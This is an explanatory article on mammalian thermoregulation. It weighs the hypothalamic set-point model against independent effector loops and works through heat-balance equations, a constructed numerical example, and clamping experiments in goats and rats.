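# Body temperature regulation by independent effector loops without a single set point

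## The hypothalamic thermostat and the reasoning behind it

Thermoregulation is an animal's control of its body temperature. In most mammals and birds, the temperature deep inside the body stays nearly constant while the surroundings warm and cool by tens of degrees. Humans usually keep theirs within a few tenths of a degree, according to Romanovsky's review *Thermoregulation* (2007). The level varies with species and time of day. In *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (2025), Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues put the daily average of unstressed mammals and birds between about 34 and 42 °C, with a daily swing typically under 2 °C in large mammals.

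From the 1960s, the standard explanation for why body temperature stays nearly constant was a thermostat in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. In this explanation, the hypothalamus compares body temperature with a target value and turns on heating or cooling to correct any difference. Mitchell and colleagues write that most thermal physiologists now reject the idea in that form.

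### Heat gain, heat loss and negative feedback

Physiologists divide the body into a core and a shell. The core consists of the deep tissues of the head, chest and abdomen, which have a rich blood supply. In practice, researchers measure core temperature at a single site, such as the rectum, oesophagus or gut. The shell is the skin and other outer tissues. *Brain Temperature* (2012) estimates that the human shell is generally 2–4 °C cooler than the core. The difference depends heavily on how far the shell's blood vessels have narrowed.

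Core temperature can hold steady only if the body gains and loses heat at the same rate. Lim (2020), in *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat*, writes the budget as

Heat storage = M ± Ra ± Cv ± Cd − E

where M is the heat from metabolism, Ra, Cv and Cd are the heat exchanged by radiation, by convection (moving air or water) and by conduction (contact), and E is the heat lost through evaporation. Metabolism only ever adds heat, and hard exercise can raise it more than tenfold. Evaporation only removes heat. The other three run from the warmer side to the cooler, so they cool the body in a cold place and warm it in a hot one. The body temperature at which gain equals loss under given conditions is the balance point.

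A thermoeffector is any response that alters this budget. Blood vessels in the skin widen to bring warm blood to the surface, where it gives off heat, and narrow to keep heat in the core. Sweating raises E, as does panting in many other animals. During intense exercise, evaporating sweat accounts for up to 80% of human heat loss, according to Lim, and people can lose 1 to 3.5 litres of fluid an hour by sweating. In the cold, muscles shiver and brown fat burns fuel to make heat. Physiologists call these involuntary responses autonomic, to distinguish them from behaviour such as moving into the shade or putting on a coat. Romanovsky considers behaviour the more powerful of the two.

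Thermoeffectors depend on temperature sensors. Those in the skin respond mostly to cold and fire most while the temperature is changing, so a blast of cold air can set off a response before the core has cooled. Other sensors lie deeper, including in the oesophagus, stomach and spinal cord. In the brain, physiologists consider the neurons in the preoptic area and the adjoining anterior hypothalamus most important. Most of the temperature sensors there are warm-sensitive, so they fire faster as they warm. Romanovsky links this to the risk of overheating. Human core temperature is only a few degrees below the upper limit of survival but a few tens of degrees above the lower one, and most heat comes from the body itself, so the sensors that detect overheating have to be inside it.

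Together, sensors and thermoeffectors produce negative feedback: a change in temperature sets off a response that opposes the change. A simple household thermostat does this by switching a heater fully on or off. Animals respond in proportion, and Mitchell and colleagues express the relation as

R − R₀ = α (T − T₀)

Here R is the output of one thermoeffector and R₀ is its resting level. T is body temperature, and T₀ is the threshold, the temperature at which output begins to depart from its resting level. The gain, α, is the change in output per degree beyond the threshold; it is positive for sweating and negative for shivering. According to the formula, sweating stays above its resting level only while body temperature is above the sweating threshold, so a person who relies on sweating in steady heat settles at a temperature above that threshold. Engineers call this lasting difference the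 load error.

### The unified controller

In the early 1960s the physiologist James D. Hardy brought the vocabulary of control engineering into the study of body temperature, and others, H. T. Hammel among them, soon took it up. The model that grew out of this work has one controller for all the thermoeffectors, a unified controller (Mitchell and colleagues write "master controller"). In its full form it works like this:

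1. Sensors in the skin, the deep tissues and the brain turn local temperatures into rates of nerve firing.
2. A network in the brain combines these signals into one integrated temperature. A common simplification is a weighted mean, w × core temperature + (1 − w) × skin temperature, where w is the share of the core.
3. The network compares the integrated temperature with a reference signal, a physical signal that stands for the desired value. That value is the set point.
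4. The difference between the two is the error.
5. The controller commands every thermoeffector according to the error. If the body is too warm, it calls for sweat and wider skin vessels; if too cold, for shivering and narrower ones.

The responses change body temperature, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle repeats. Many early versions of the model used hypothalamic temperature instead of the integrated temperature.

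The model was attractive partly because thermoeffectors look coordinated. Animals seldom shiver and sweat at the same time, and they typically use responses that need a lot of energy or water only after those that need less. A single network responding to a single error would explain this, but Romanovsky points out that nobody has found such a network experimentally.

Hammel's evidence came largely from dogs. *Neurones and Temperature Regulation* (Hammel, 1965) compared hypothalamic temperature with the animals' responses in hot, neutral and cold surroundings, and during rest, sleep, exercise and fever. The size of each response behaved as if it were proportional to the difference between hypothalamic temperature and a set point. But this fit the data only if the set point rose in the cold and in fever, and fell in the heat and at the onset of sleep or exercise.

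The model needed a set point that could move. *The Stimulation of Hypothalamic Neurones by Changes in Ambient Temperature* cites work on cats, sheep, calves and dogs in which investigators generally detected no change in hypothalamic temperature while the animals began and kept up vigorous responses to heat or cold. A controller with a fixed set point and no input except hypothalamic temperature would not have responded. Hammel and his colleagues had already suggested in 1963 that a warming skin lowers the set point and a cooling skin raises it, which creates an error without any change in hypothalamic temperature. But if the set point can shift with skin temperature, sleep, exercise and fever, an investigator can find one to fit almost any pairing of temperature and response, unless something measurable fixes in advance how far it moves.

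Theodor Benzinger arrived at the set point through experiments on people. *Heat regulation* (Benzinger, 1969) describes these experiments, begun in 1958, in which a thermometer at the eardrum tracked central temperature while a calorimeter, a chamber that measures the heat a body gives off, tracked sweating. The results did not support the older theory that sweating follows the average temperature of the skin. Benzinger also wanted the set point to be something an anatomist could locate. Mitchell and colleagues quote him requiring it to be a property "of a definable anatomical or histological substrate".

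Hardy had a candidate. Physiologists had found neurons in the preoptic area and the front of the hypothalamus that keep firing at much the same rate as the tissue warms or cools, and their steady output looked like a natural reference signal. Hammel's network shows how the comparison might work. Warm-sensitive neurons excite the cells that drive heat loss and inhibit the cells that drive heat production, and the temperature-insensitive neurons do the reverse. Suppose the warm-sensitive neurons fire at a rate a + bT and the insensitive ones at a constant rate c. A heat-loss cell that adds the first input and subtracts the second receives a net drive of

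a + bT − c = b (T − T₀), with T₀ = (c − a)/b

This is a proportional controller with T₀ as its set point, and anything that raises c raises T₀. In this model, effector cells can weigh the two inputs differently, and where the weights differ, so do the set points. Mitchell and colleagues stress that Hammel described set points as specific to each thermoeffector from the beginning, and they call the single set point for the whole system "an historical aberration".

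The insensitive neurons were weak evidence for a reference signal. They are the majority in the region. *Calcitonin gene-related peptide alters the firing rates* (2008) reports that only about 30% of neurons there are warm-sensitive. A constant firing rate during warming doesn't show whether a neuron supplies the reference or has no part in temperature regulation.

### Heating and cooling the hypothalamus

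The experiments that made the model persuasive used a thermode, a probe that heats or cools the brain tissue around it. In a survey of the technique, Spector describes thermodes that stayed in healthy animals for up to two years. Fusco, Hammel and Hardy instead implanted permanent tubes and slid a thermode and a temperature sensor into them for each experiment. With this equipment, investigators could change the temperature of the hypothalamus without first heating or chilling the whole animal.

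Warming the preoptic area and the front of the hypothalamus triggers heat loss in general, and cooling them triggers heat production. Mitchell and colleagues report that in mammals, a change of only about 1 °C in hypothalamic temperature can evoke the full range of autonomic responses normally seen under heat or cold stress. By contrast, stimulating some sites in the brainstem may activate particular responses selectively. If one small region can evoke the full range of responses, the obvious interpretation is that it contains a controller.

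Several separate pathways with sensors in the same place would give the same result as a single thermostat, because a thermode warms all the temperature-sensitive cells within its reach at once, whatever those cells connect to. The early experimenters also could not be sure how far the heat spread. Some thermodes had no insulation along the shank and so heated tissue above the target, and Spector notes that nobody knew how much heat escaped even from insulated ones.

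The hypothalamus responds to experimental changes of a few tenths of a degree in its own temperature, but sometimes does not respond to larger changes that arise naturally. Mitchell and colleagues cite unrestrained pigs whose hypothalamic temperature often drifted by 1 °C with no apparent thermoeffector response. The physiologist John Bligh drew attention to this anomaly in 1966, and it still has no accepted explanation.

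These problems carried less weight because the idea of a set point also explained other observations easily. In this account, a feverish patient shivers while already hot because the set point has risen, and core temperature rises and falls over the day because the set point does.

### From a goal to an integrator

The idea of a hypothalamic thermostat also drew on a more general argument, which researchers applied to feeding and drinking as well. The physiological psychologist Evelyn Satinoff set out and re-examined this argument in *A Reevaluation of the Concept of the Homeostatic Organization of Temperature Regulation* (1983). An animal with a physiological deficit acts to reduce it, and in that sense its behaviour has a goal. The goal is an ideal state, which control theorists call a set point. Since the nervous system controls behaviour, it seemed reasonable to look for a counterpart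 of the set point in the brain. The hypothalamus was the most likely place, because stimulating it elicits whole patterns of goal-directed behaviour and damaging it destroys them.

Satinoff identified the major assumption of this research, that because an animal's responses combine to serve a goal, "there must be an integrator in the brain" that combines them. An animal's responses to heat and cold do work together, but this shows only that something makes them do so. It could be a single structure in the brain, or it could be the one body that all the responses heat and cool. Satinoff had already proposed several controllers in place of one in 1978.

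In Romanovsky's version of the rival proposal, each thermoeffector has its own control loop, with its own nerve pathways and threshold, and no network computes an integrated temperature or compares it with a set point. The loops stay coordinated because each responds to body temperature, which all of them change.

The thermostat model has lost little support outside the specialty. Lim's review describes a hypothalamic thermostat that compares skin and core signals with a set point, and a clinical paper, *Recurrent Hypothermia and Autonomic Dysfunction Secondary to Shapiro Syndrome*, also describes a hypothalamic thermostat that coordinates the responses. Students are taught the same model. Macmillan Learning's *Figure 29.13 The Hypothalamus Regulates Body Temperature* illustrates it with Hammel's experiments on dogs, and Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 10.3* explains fever as a resetting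 of the thermostat. The question is not entirely settled among researchers either. *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* (2023) presents both models and says that how the brain coordinates these responses is unresolved.

The thermostat model persists partly because it works well in lectures. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system: A difficult to teach concept*, Imeri (2017) recalls teaching it to medical students in Milan as one of the best and easiest examples of a homeostatic circuit. He came across the idea of independent loops while preparing a course to which he had invited Romanovsky, found it convincing, and had to redraw his slides.

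## How separate loops can hold one temperature: models and a worked example

If no network in the brain compares body temperature with a set point, something else must explain why body temperature settles at a steady level and why sweating and shivering seldom work against each other. Simple models of separate loops explain both, and readers can do the arithmetic by hand.

### Proportional control and the hydraulic tank

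Thermoeffectors work by proportional control. Until body temperature, T, passes an effector's threshold, T₀, the effector's output, R, stays at its resting level, R₀. Beyond the threshold, output changes in proportion to the distance from it, so R − R₀ = α (T − T₀). For sweating, R₀ is zero. For heat production, it is the resting metabolic rate, to which shivering adds. Mitchell and colleagues expect the true curves to be S-shaped, but over the usual range of body temperatures researchers often cannot distinguish them statistically from straight lines.

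Dividing both sides by the gain, α, gives the size of the load error:

T − T₀ = (R − R₀) / α

Suppose sweating has a gain of 400 W per °C and must remove 40 W. Body temperature then has to stay 0.1 °C above the sweating threshold for as long as the extra heat keeps coming. If it fell back to the threshold, sweating would stop and the body would warm up again. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to a car on a steep hill, which keeps its speed only while the driver keeps the pedal down. A larger gain shrinks the 0.1 °C gap, called the load error, but only an infinite gain would remove it. Very high gains also cause overshoot, because nerve signals and heat take time to travel and the strong response arrives late.

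Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the principle with a water tank, in which the water level stands for body temperature. The tank has an inlet valve and an outlet valve, each with a lever and a float. When extra water runs in, the level rises and lifts the float that opens the outlet. The outlet opens wider until water leaves as fast as it enters. The level then stops rising but stays higher than before, because the valve stays open only while the float is raised. If the tank leaks, the level falls until the inlet replaces water as fast as it leaks out, and then stays low. Once the disturbance ends, the level returns to where it started.

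The tank also compensates for faults. If something partly blocks the outlet, the level rises further and opens the valve wider until the flows match again. Similarly, sweat evaporates less easily in humid air, so body temperature rises and sweating increases until heat loss matches heat production again, at a higher temperature.

The water level depends on the floats, the levers and how much water is flowing. Changing the length of a lever changes the gain and therefore the level at which the flows balance. No part of the tank represents a correct level or compares the actual level with it. An engineer could choose levers that produce a particular level, but that target would exist in the engineer's plans, not as a signal in the tank.

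### Feedback without a reference signal

The German physiologist Jürgen Werner put the same point in general terms in *The concept of regulation for human body temperature* (1980). For feedback to be negative, the closed loop must contain an odd number of negative relations. A relation is negative if an increase in one quantity reduces the next. In a shivering loop driven by warm-sensitive neurons, a warmer body makes these neurons fire faster, which reduces shivering. This is the loop's one negative relation. Less shivering produces less heat, so the original rise in temperature leads to a fall. With two negative relations, each rise in temperature would cause a further rise.

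In a later paper, Werner (1986), in *Do Black-Box Models of Thermoregulation Still Have Any Research Value?*, compared four ways in which theorists had built this change of sign into their models:

- The thermoeffectors oppose the body's passive heat exchange, and the sign changes somewhere in the loop without any separate subtraction.
- A controller subtracts the measured temperature from a reference signal, as in the thermostat model.
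- Two groups of temperature signals, one positive and one negative, balance each other.
- The system measures heat flow and balances heat production against heat loss.

Werner argued that a closed loop with one change of sign is enough for proportional control. The loop still regulates without reference signals or opposing groups of sensors, and he called designs that add them "unproven special forms" of the simpler one.

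Balancing heat flows alone would not control temperature. John Brobeck, an early thermal physiologist, compared it to keeping a bank account steady by matching deposits to withdrawals without checking the balance. If the two failed to match, nothing would correct the error. Mitchell and colleagues add that researchers have not found heat-flow sensors in the body.

Werner also showed why a temperature that appears in an equation need not be a set point. He and his colleagues fitted equations to the responses of rabbits, which adjust their skin blood flow almost entirely through their ears. Their equation for ear blood flow, in millilitres per minute, was

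B = 1,600 (core temperature − 45.4) + 300 × skin temperature

within a lower and an upper limit. With the skin at 34 °C, ear blood flow begins to rise at a core temperature of about 39.0 °C. With the skin at 30 °C, it begins at about 39.8 °C. The 45.4 °C in the equation is well above the normal temperature of any mammal. It fixes where the line lies on the graph, and Werner stated that it is not a reference temperature.

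Feketa, Birkoben and colleagues (2023) built a loop of this kind as an electronic circuit, described in *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms*. The circuit has two oscillators that produce voltage spikes, roughly as neurons do. Warming makes one oscillator spike faster and the other more slowly. One oscillator's spikes charge a capacitor, and the other's discharge it. The resulting voltage drives a Peltier element, which heats or cools a plate depending on the voltage. The plate's temperature feeds back to the oscillators.

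When a lamp heated the surrounding air past 40 °C, the plate settled below 30 °C. Changing how strongly the oscillators inhibited each other then lowered the settled temperature from 29 to 27 °C. Feketa and colleagues call this temperature a set point, by which they mean the temperature at which the two oscillators' effects cancel out. They could not calculate it in advance.

The circuit provides only limited evidence against reference signals because it includes a constant voltage that shifts the settled temperature. The researchers adjusted this voltage to bring the plate close to room temperature. The voltage plays a similar role to the constant firing rate in Hammel's network, although it does not represent a temperature that anyone chose. The circuit also has only one effector, so it cannot show how several would work together.

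### From separate sensors to a coordinated response

Kobayashi and his colleagues proposed a model in which each loop is a chain of neurons connecting a temperature sensor to an effector cell. The sensor fires when it reaches its activation temperature, and the signal travels along the chain. If enough sensors fire, the animal responds. In this model, no network converts the firing back into a temperature, calculates an average or separately determines the response. The feeling of cold is a by-product of activity in the neurons that trigger cold defence. Kobayashi wanted to rename the sensors thermostats, because each one switches on at its own temperature. Romanovsky accepted the model but kept the word "sensor".

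Many switches of this kind can together produce a smooth response. If 100 sensors have thresholds spread evenly between 37.1 and 38.1 °C, and each adds 1 W of heat loss when it fires, heat loss begins at 37.1 °C and increases by 100 W per °C, which is proportional control.

Werner's model combined several loops. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, core and skin temperature determine how fast the sensors fire, and the firing gives a weighted mean of the two temperatures. This mean drives shivering, skin blood flow and sweating, each with its own threshold and gain. The three responses then change core and skin temperature. Werner solved these relations as simultaneous equations and found only one core temperature at which the body neither gains nor loses heat.

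How separate loops can hold one temperature is easiest to see if a single temperature stands for the whole body. As the body warms, it loses more heat to the air, sends more blood to the skin, sweats more and shivers less. Its net heat gain therefore falls steadily and can pass through zero at only one temperature. Below that temperature the body gains heat, and above it the body loses heat, so it returns to the same temperature after a disturbance. In *Modeling Homeostatic Responses to Heat and Cold*, a 1996 handbook chapter, Werner plotted the body's passive heat exchange and its thermoeffector responses on the same graph, and the curves cross at the balance point.

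Werner's model feeds the same weighted mean of core and skin temperature to every response. Mitchell and colleagues consider this a holdover from the unified controller. Their own version uses different weights for each thermoeffector and adds behaviour as another loop.

In Romanovsky's account, coordination depends on the thresholds. When one thermoeffector becomes active, body temperature moves closer to the thresholds of some thermoeffectors and further from those of others. For example, if a person's skin vessels widen and stop body temperature from rising, it never reaches the sweating threshold, and no signal has to pass from the blood vessels to the sweat glands. Romanovsky's later review, *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018), calls the result a "dynamic federation of independent thermoeffector loops".

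The responses start in an order set by their thresholds. Imeri teaches his students that responses that use less energy or water have thresholds closer to normal body temperature, so they start first. Skin vessels narrow before shivering starts in the cold and widen before sweating starts in the heat. But one response doesn't have to reach its limit before the next begins. Mitchell and colleagues point out that evaporative cooling can start well before the skin vessels are fully open.

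Thresholds at different temperatures also leave a gap between cold defence and heat defence, called the interthreshold zone. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* defines it as the range of body temperatures in which no thermoeffector is active. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that mammals and birds must always have at least one heat-loss response active, because their metabolism never stops producing heat. The two claims conflict only if passive loss alone can never remove all the heat produced at rest. That depends partly on whether ordinary blood flow through the skin counts as passive loss or as a response.

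In *Multiple thermoregulatory effectors with independent central controls*, McAllen, Tanaka and colleagues (2010) suggest that thermoeffectors evolved one at a time, each on top of those that already existed. A new response would have been useful as soon as it reacted to body temperature in the right direction. The loops may therefore need no nerve connections between them for coordination. This makes separate loops plausible, but it doesn't rule out connections that evolved later.

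Skin temperature signals help these loops work better. In 2007, Romanovsky described them as feedforward signals, which let the body respond to heat or cold before core temperature changes. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* instead describes signals from hairy skin as auxiliary feedback, which speeds up the response and reduces the load error. In this account, only hairless skin, such as that of the palms, provides feedforward signals, which guide behaviour.

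Skin signals reduce the load error. Suppose sweating responds to 0.9 × core temperature + 0.1 × skin temperature. If a hot room warms the skin by 3 °C, the effect on sweating is the same as if the core had warmed by 0.33 °C, so sweating starts earlier and the core warms less.

### A worked example

The following example is constructed. Its figures are round numbers for an imaginary adult, not measurements. One temperature stands for the whole body, and every response follows a straight line:

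- Resting metabolism produces 80 W of heat.
- The body passively loses 5 W for every degree by which it is warmer than the air.
- Vasodilation, the widening of blood vessels in the skin, begins at 37.1 °C and removes another 100 W per °C.
- Sweating begins at 37.3 °C and removes 400 W per °C.
- Shivering begins below 36.5 °C and adds 200 W per °C.

In air at 21 °C, passive heat loss equals resting heat production when 5 (T − 21) = 80, which gives a body temperature of 37.00 °C. This is inside the interthreshold zone, so no thermoeffector is active.

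Now the person does light work that produces an extra 40 W of heat. With passive loss alone, body temperature would have to reach 45 °C before the body could lose all 120 W. Vasodilation and sweating begin long before that, and the heat balance becomes

120 = 5 (T − 21) + 100 (T − 37.1) + 400 (T − 37.3)

The solution is 37.34 °C. Passive loss removes 82 W, vasodilation 24 W and sweating 15 W (the figures are rounded).

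In air at 11 °C, without the extra heat, passive loss alone would let the body cool to 27 °C. With shivering, the balance is

80 + 200 (36.5 − T) = 5 (T − 11)

and body temperature settles at 36.27 °C, with 46 W of shivering. So in both cases the body stays within 0.8 °C of its resting temperature, although 37.00 °C does not appear anywhere in the list of assumptions.

A single formula covers these results. Let k be the passive loss per degree, and let Tₚ be the temperature the body would reach with passive loss alone. For each active thermoeffector, let gᵢ be the size of its gain and Tᵢ its threshold. Then

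T = (k Tₚ + Σ gᵢ Tᵢ) / (k + Σ gᵢ)

The balance point is a weighted average of the passive temperature and the thresholds of the active responses, in which thermoeffectors with high gains have the most weight. During light work, passive loss has a weight of only 5 out of 505, so a passive temperature of 45 °C has little effect on the balance point.

Mitchell and colleagues note that the gain of sweating increases as people acclimatise to heat. Suppose the person in the example works harder and produces an extra 200 W. Under the formula, body temperature settles at 37.65 °C. If acclimatisation doubles the gain of sweating to 800 W per °C, body temperature settles at 37.50 °C instead, even though the sweating threshold is the same.

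### Changing the loops

Suppose the person cannot sweat. With the extra 40 W, body temperature rises to 37.48 °C instead of 37.34 °C. At that temperature, vasodilation removes 38 W instead of 24 W, which makes up for the missing sweat. No part of the system has to detect that sweating has failed or reassign its share of the heat loss to the blood vessels. In air at 11 °C, body temperature is still 36.27 °C, because sweating was already inactive in that case.

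In the next case, all three thresholds are 1 °C higher, roughly as in many accounts of fever. At rest in air at 21 °C, the person's temperature of 37.00 °C is now below the new shivering threshold of 37.5 °C, so shivering begins and body temperature rises to 37.49 °C. It stops there because only about 2 W of shivering is enough to hold it just below the threshold. Body temperature has risen by about half a degree, although every threshold rose by a full degree.

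In air at 11 °C, the same change raises body temperature from 36.27 to 37.24 °C, almost the full degree, because shivering was already active there and has a much higher gain than passive loss. The effect of a threshold shift on body temperature therefore depends on the surroundings.

Suppose the shivering threshold alone rises to 37.6 °C. In air at 21 °C, body temperature then settles at 37.35 °C. This is below the shivering threshold but above the thresholds for vasodilation and sweating, so all three responses are active. Shivering produces 49 W of heat, and vasodilation and sweating remove 47 W of it. The person uses over 60% more energy than at rest and becomes about a third of a degree warmer.

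| Condition | Body temperature | Passive loss | Vasodilation | Sweating | Shivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, air at 21 °C | 37.00 °C | 80 W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra 40 W, air at 21 °C | 37.34 °C | 82 W | 24 W | 15 W | 0 |
| Rest, air at 11 °C | 36.27 °C | 126 W | 0 | 0 | 46 W |
| Extra 40 W, no sweating | 37.48 °C | 82 W | 38 W | 0 | 0 |
| All thresholds 1 °C higher, rest, air at 21 °C | 37.49 °C | 82 W | 0 | 0 | 2 W |
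| Shivering threshold at 37.6 °C, rest, air at 21 °C | 37.35 °C | 82 W | 25 W | 22 W | 49 W |

The shared body temperature therefore keeps independent loops from conflicting only if the thresholds for heat defence are above the threshold for cold defence. If the thresholds overlap, the loops still settle at one temperature, but they waste energy and water. The model of separate loops assumes that something keeps the thresholds in the right order, whether evolution, development or a common influence on the nerve pathways.

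The example has no separate skin temperature, no delays and no upper limit on any response. It also leaves out the narrowing of skin blood vessels, which lets people stay comfortable over a wider range of air temperatures than the example allows. The example shows that separate loops could hold a steady temperature, but not that mammals regulate theirs this way.

### Why steady temperatures cannot identify the design

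A unified controller can produce exactly the same results. Give it a set point of 36.8 °C and let it calculate one error, e = T − 36.8. Then give each thermoeffector a dead band, a range of error within which it does not respond:

- Vasodilation removes 100 (e − 0.3) W when e is above 0.3.
- Sweating removes 400 (e − 0.5) W when e is above 0.5.
- Shivering adds 200 (−e − 0.3) W when e is below −0.3.

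Vasodilation again starts at 37.1 °C, sweating at 37.3 °C and shivering below 36.5 °C. The gains are also the same, so the responses and balance points are identical.

An investigator also could not recover the set point from these results. A controller with a set point of 37.0 °C would produce the same curves with dead bands of 0.1 °C for vasodilation, 0.3 °C for sweating and 0.5 °C for shivering. In general, each threshold equals the set point plus or minus a dead band, and the investigator can determine only the thresholds from the data. Tracking body temperature from minute to minute would not help unless the shared controller added a delay or memory of its own.

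An investigator can also wrongly infer from a temperature's stability that the system senses it. Mitchell and colleagues describe an insulated flask of water in a thermostat-controlled water bath. The water in the flask varies less in temperature than the bath, although the thermostat does not measure the flask's temperature. Similarly, core temperature could be steadier than skin temperature even if the body regulated only skin temperature.

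Telling the designs apart requires an intervention that affects them differently, such as changing core and skin temperature separately. A unified controller drives every thermoeffector from a single integrated temperature, which is a weighted mean of core and skin temperature. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for the core and 0.1 for the skin. Warming the core by 0.5 °C and cooling the skin by 4.5 °C would leave the mean unchanged, so no response should change. With separate loops, sweating might use a core weight of 0.9 and shivering a core weight of 0.7. The same experiment would then leave sweating unchanged but lower the input to shivering by 1.0 °C. If the weights differ in this way, no single integrated temperature can explain all the responses.

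This kind of experiment requires clamping, or holding some body temperatures constant while changing others. Mitchell and colleagues explain that in an intact animal the responses alter the temperatures that drive them, so input and output are not independent. Clamping removes part of this feedback.

Another approach is to look for influences that shift only one threshold. In a unified controller with fixed dead bands, changing the set point moves every threshold by the same amount, whereas separate loops allow each threshold to move by itself. Romanovsky considers independent shifts "a rather strong argument" against a single controller. A unified controller could still produce them if its dead bands changed, but then the dead bands would explain the result rather than the set point. Thresholds that move together are less informative, because a single chemical signal could act on several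 separate loops at once.

Damage can also help distinguish a shared comparator from separate loops, depending on where it occurs. Blocking the sweat glands raises body temperature to 37.48 °C in both versions of the worked example, so it can't distinguish them. Destroying a shared comparator should disturb every thermoeffector at once, whereas damage to the central part of one separate loop should spare the others. But losing every response at once would not prove that a comparator existed, because separate loops may share sensors or nerve fibres.

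### Integral control

Proportional control leaves a load error, but engineers can remove it with integral control. An integral controller keeps adjusting its output for as long as an error remains:

rate of change of output = c × (T − Tᵣ)

Here Tᵣ is the reference value and c determines how quickly the output changes. Output can stop changing only when T equals Tᵣ. If sweating worked this way with a reference of 37.3 °C, it would keep increasing during light work until body temperature returned to exactly 37.3 °C. Sweating would then stay at the level needed to hold that temperature, because the controller's output reflects the accumulated past error. Cruise control in a car typically includes an integral term, which lets it hold the same speed on a hill as on a flat road.

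The circuit that Feketa and colleagues built comes close to this. Its capacitor adds up the spikes from the two oscillators, but the stored signal also leaks away. In their equations,

rate of change of u = −γu + h(T)

where u is the stored signal, γ is the rate of leakage and h(T) is the difference between the effects of the two oscillators. When u stops changing, it equals h(T)/γ. This is again an output that depends on the current temperature, so a load error remains. A slower leak makes the error smaller. Without any leak, u could settle only where h(T) is zero, and the circuit would be a true integral controller.

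Body temperature regulation seems to use proportional rather than integral control. According to Mitchell and colleagues, researchers have found proportional control in every mammal and bird system studied, and the stable temperature varies with the size of the heat or cold load. Separate loops also coexist more easily under proportional control, because integral loops are much less tolerant of incompatible settings.

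A variant of the constructed example leaves out vasodilation and treats sweating and shivering as integral loops. With references of 37.3 °C for sweating and 36.5 °C for shivering, the two loops do not conflict. Between those temperatures, both outputs fall to zero.

If the shivering reference is raised to 37.6 °C, the loops cannot reach a steady state, because the sweating loop settles only at 37.3 °C and the shivering loop only at 37.6 °C. If both loops adjust at the same rate, body temperature hovers around 37.45 °C. That is above the sweating reference and below the shivering reference, so both sweating and shivering keep increasing. The extra sweating removes the extra heat from shivering, which keeps body temperature nearly constant.

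The escalation ends when either shivering or sweating reaches its maximum. Suppose shivering cannot exceed 300 W but sweating can go higher. Once shivering reaches its limit, sweating increases a little more and brings body temperature down to 37.3 °C. The person then keeps shivering at full strength while losing almost 300 W through sweat. If sweating reached its limit first, body temperature would instead settle at 37.6 °C.

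With proportional control, the same mismatch caused 49 W of shivering, and a smaller overlap between the thresholds would have caused less. But integral control would eventually drive one of the responses to its limit even if the mismatch were only 0.01 °C, although this would take longer.

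## Clamps and nerve recordings: what drives each effector

Investigators must learn which body temperatures drive each thermoeffector, and how strongly, to tell one controller from several separate loops. Observing an intact animal is a poor way to learn this because its thermoeffectors keep changing those temperatures.

### What a closed loop hides

The constructed example with round numbers illustrates the problem if sweating is the person's only response. During light work in air at 21 °C, two relations then hold at once:

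sweating = 400 (T − 37.3)

sweating = 120 − 5 (T − 21)

The first describes how the nervous system responds to temperature, and the second is the heat balance. Body temperature settles where both are true, at 37.40 °C with 38 W of sweating.

If only the workload varies, the settled points all lie on the first line, and the investigator can read the gain and the threshold from a graph. If the workload stays the same but the sweating threshold rises to 37.8 °C, perhaps because of the time of day, body temperature settles higher, at 37.89 °C, and sweating falls to 36 W. An investigator who plotted the two points would find a slope of −5 W per °C and might conclude that warming suppresses sweating, but the slope comes from the body's passive heat loss. In real data both the load and the threshold may vary, and the slope through the scattered points need not match either line.

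Gain is also hard to measure when a response has more than one input. The traditional method relates sweat rate to a core temperature, often rectal temperature, while a person heats up. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this gives repeatable results only if skin temperature stays constant or changes consistently with core temperature. Suppose sweating depends on 0.9 × core temperature + 0.1 × skin temperature, again with a gain of 400 W per °C. Warming the core alone by 1 °C increases sweating by 360 W. In a hot room that warms the skin by 3 °C and the core by 0.3 °C, sweating increases by 228 W. Ignoring the skin would give a core gain of 760 W per °C, more than twice the true value of 360 W per °C.

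Measuring too soon also causes errors, because human core temperature may take more than an hour to settle after a change in exercise or surroundings. Until then, a rectal or even an oesophageal thermometer may not reflect the temperature of the rest of the core.

### Clamping and the goat experiments

Engineers would solve the problem by opening the loop, so that the input still affects the output but the output no longer affects the input. Nobody can do that in an intact animal, so researchers use clamping instead, with equipment outside the body that cancels the effect of the animal's own responses. If a goat pants while a heat exchanger holds its blood at 40 °C, the exchanger replaces the heat that panting removes, so the goat keeps panting without lowering the temperature that drives it.

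Varying the temperature of one part of the body while holding the others fixed gives a gain and a threshold for that part. Repeating the experiment with another part gives a second gain, and the ratio of the two gains gives the relative weights of the two parts.

The physiologist Claus Jessen held the skin temperature of goats constant with a water bath and spray, and used heat exchangers in their blood vessels to set trunk and brain temperatures independently. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these and related experiments showed that sensors in the trunk and the brain contribute about equally to the control of heat production and evaporative heat loss. The deep tissue of the legs mattered much less. When experimenters cooled it in overheated goats while holding the temperature of the rest of the body constant, evaporative heat loss through breathing fell only slightly.

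The goat experiments are strong evidence against a controller that responds only to hypothalamic temperature, because trunk temperature had about as much influence as the temperature of the whole brain. The results are consistent with a unified controller that averages several temperatures. Such a controller would give the trunk and brain the same relative weights in cold defence and heat defence, which is roughly what the experiments found. Separate loops would produce the same result if they used the same deep sensors in similar proportions.

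Investigators have also searched blood vessels, the right side of the heart and the lungs for a sensor that could supply an average temperature without any calculation in the brain, but have found no temperature receptors. The mixed venous blood returning to the heart would suit such a sensor because it has collected heat from the whole body. In one human experiment, abrupt changes in sweating at the start and end of work accompanied temperature changes in the femoral vein, the main vein of the thigh, in one subject but not in another.

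Researchers can also clamp body temperatures without putting heat exchangers in the blood vessels. In rats, a water-filled thermode in the abdomen can move hypothalamic temperature between 35 and 41 °C while a water jacket holds skin temperature constant. The same equipment can vary skin temperature between 22 and 42 °C while hypothalamic temperature stays fixed. However, the thermode warms the trunk as well as the brain, so this arrangement cannot separate the two as Jessen's did. In humans, researchers have used less invasive methods to clamp some body temperatures while changing others.

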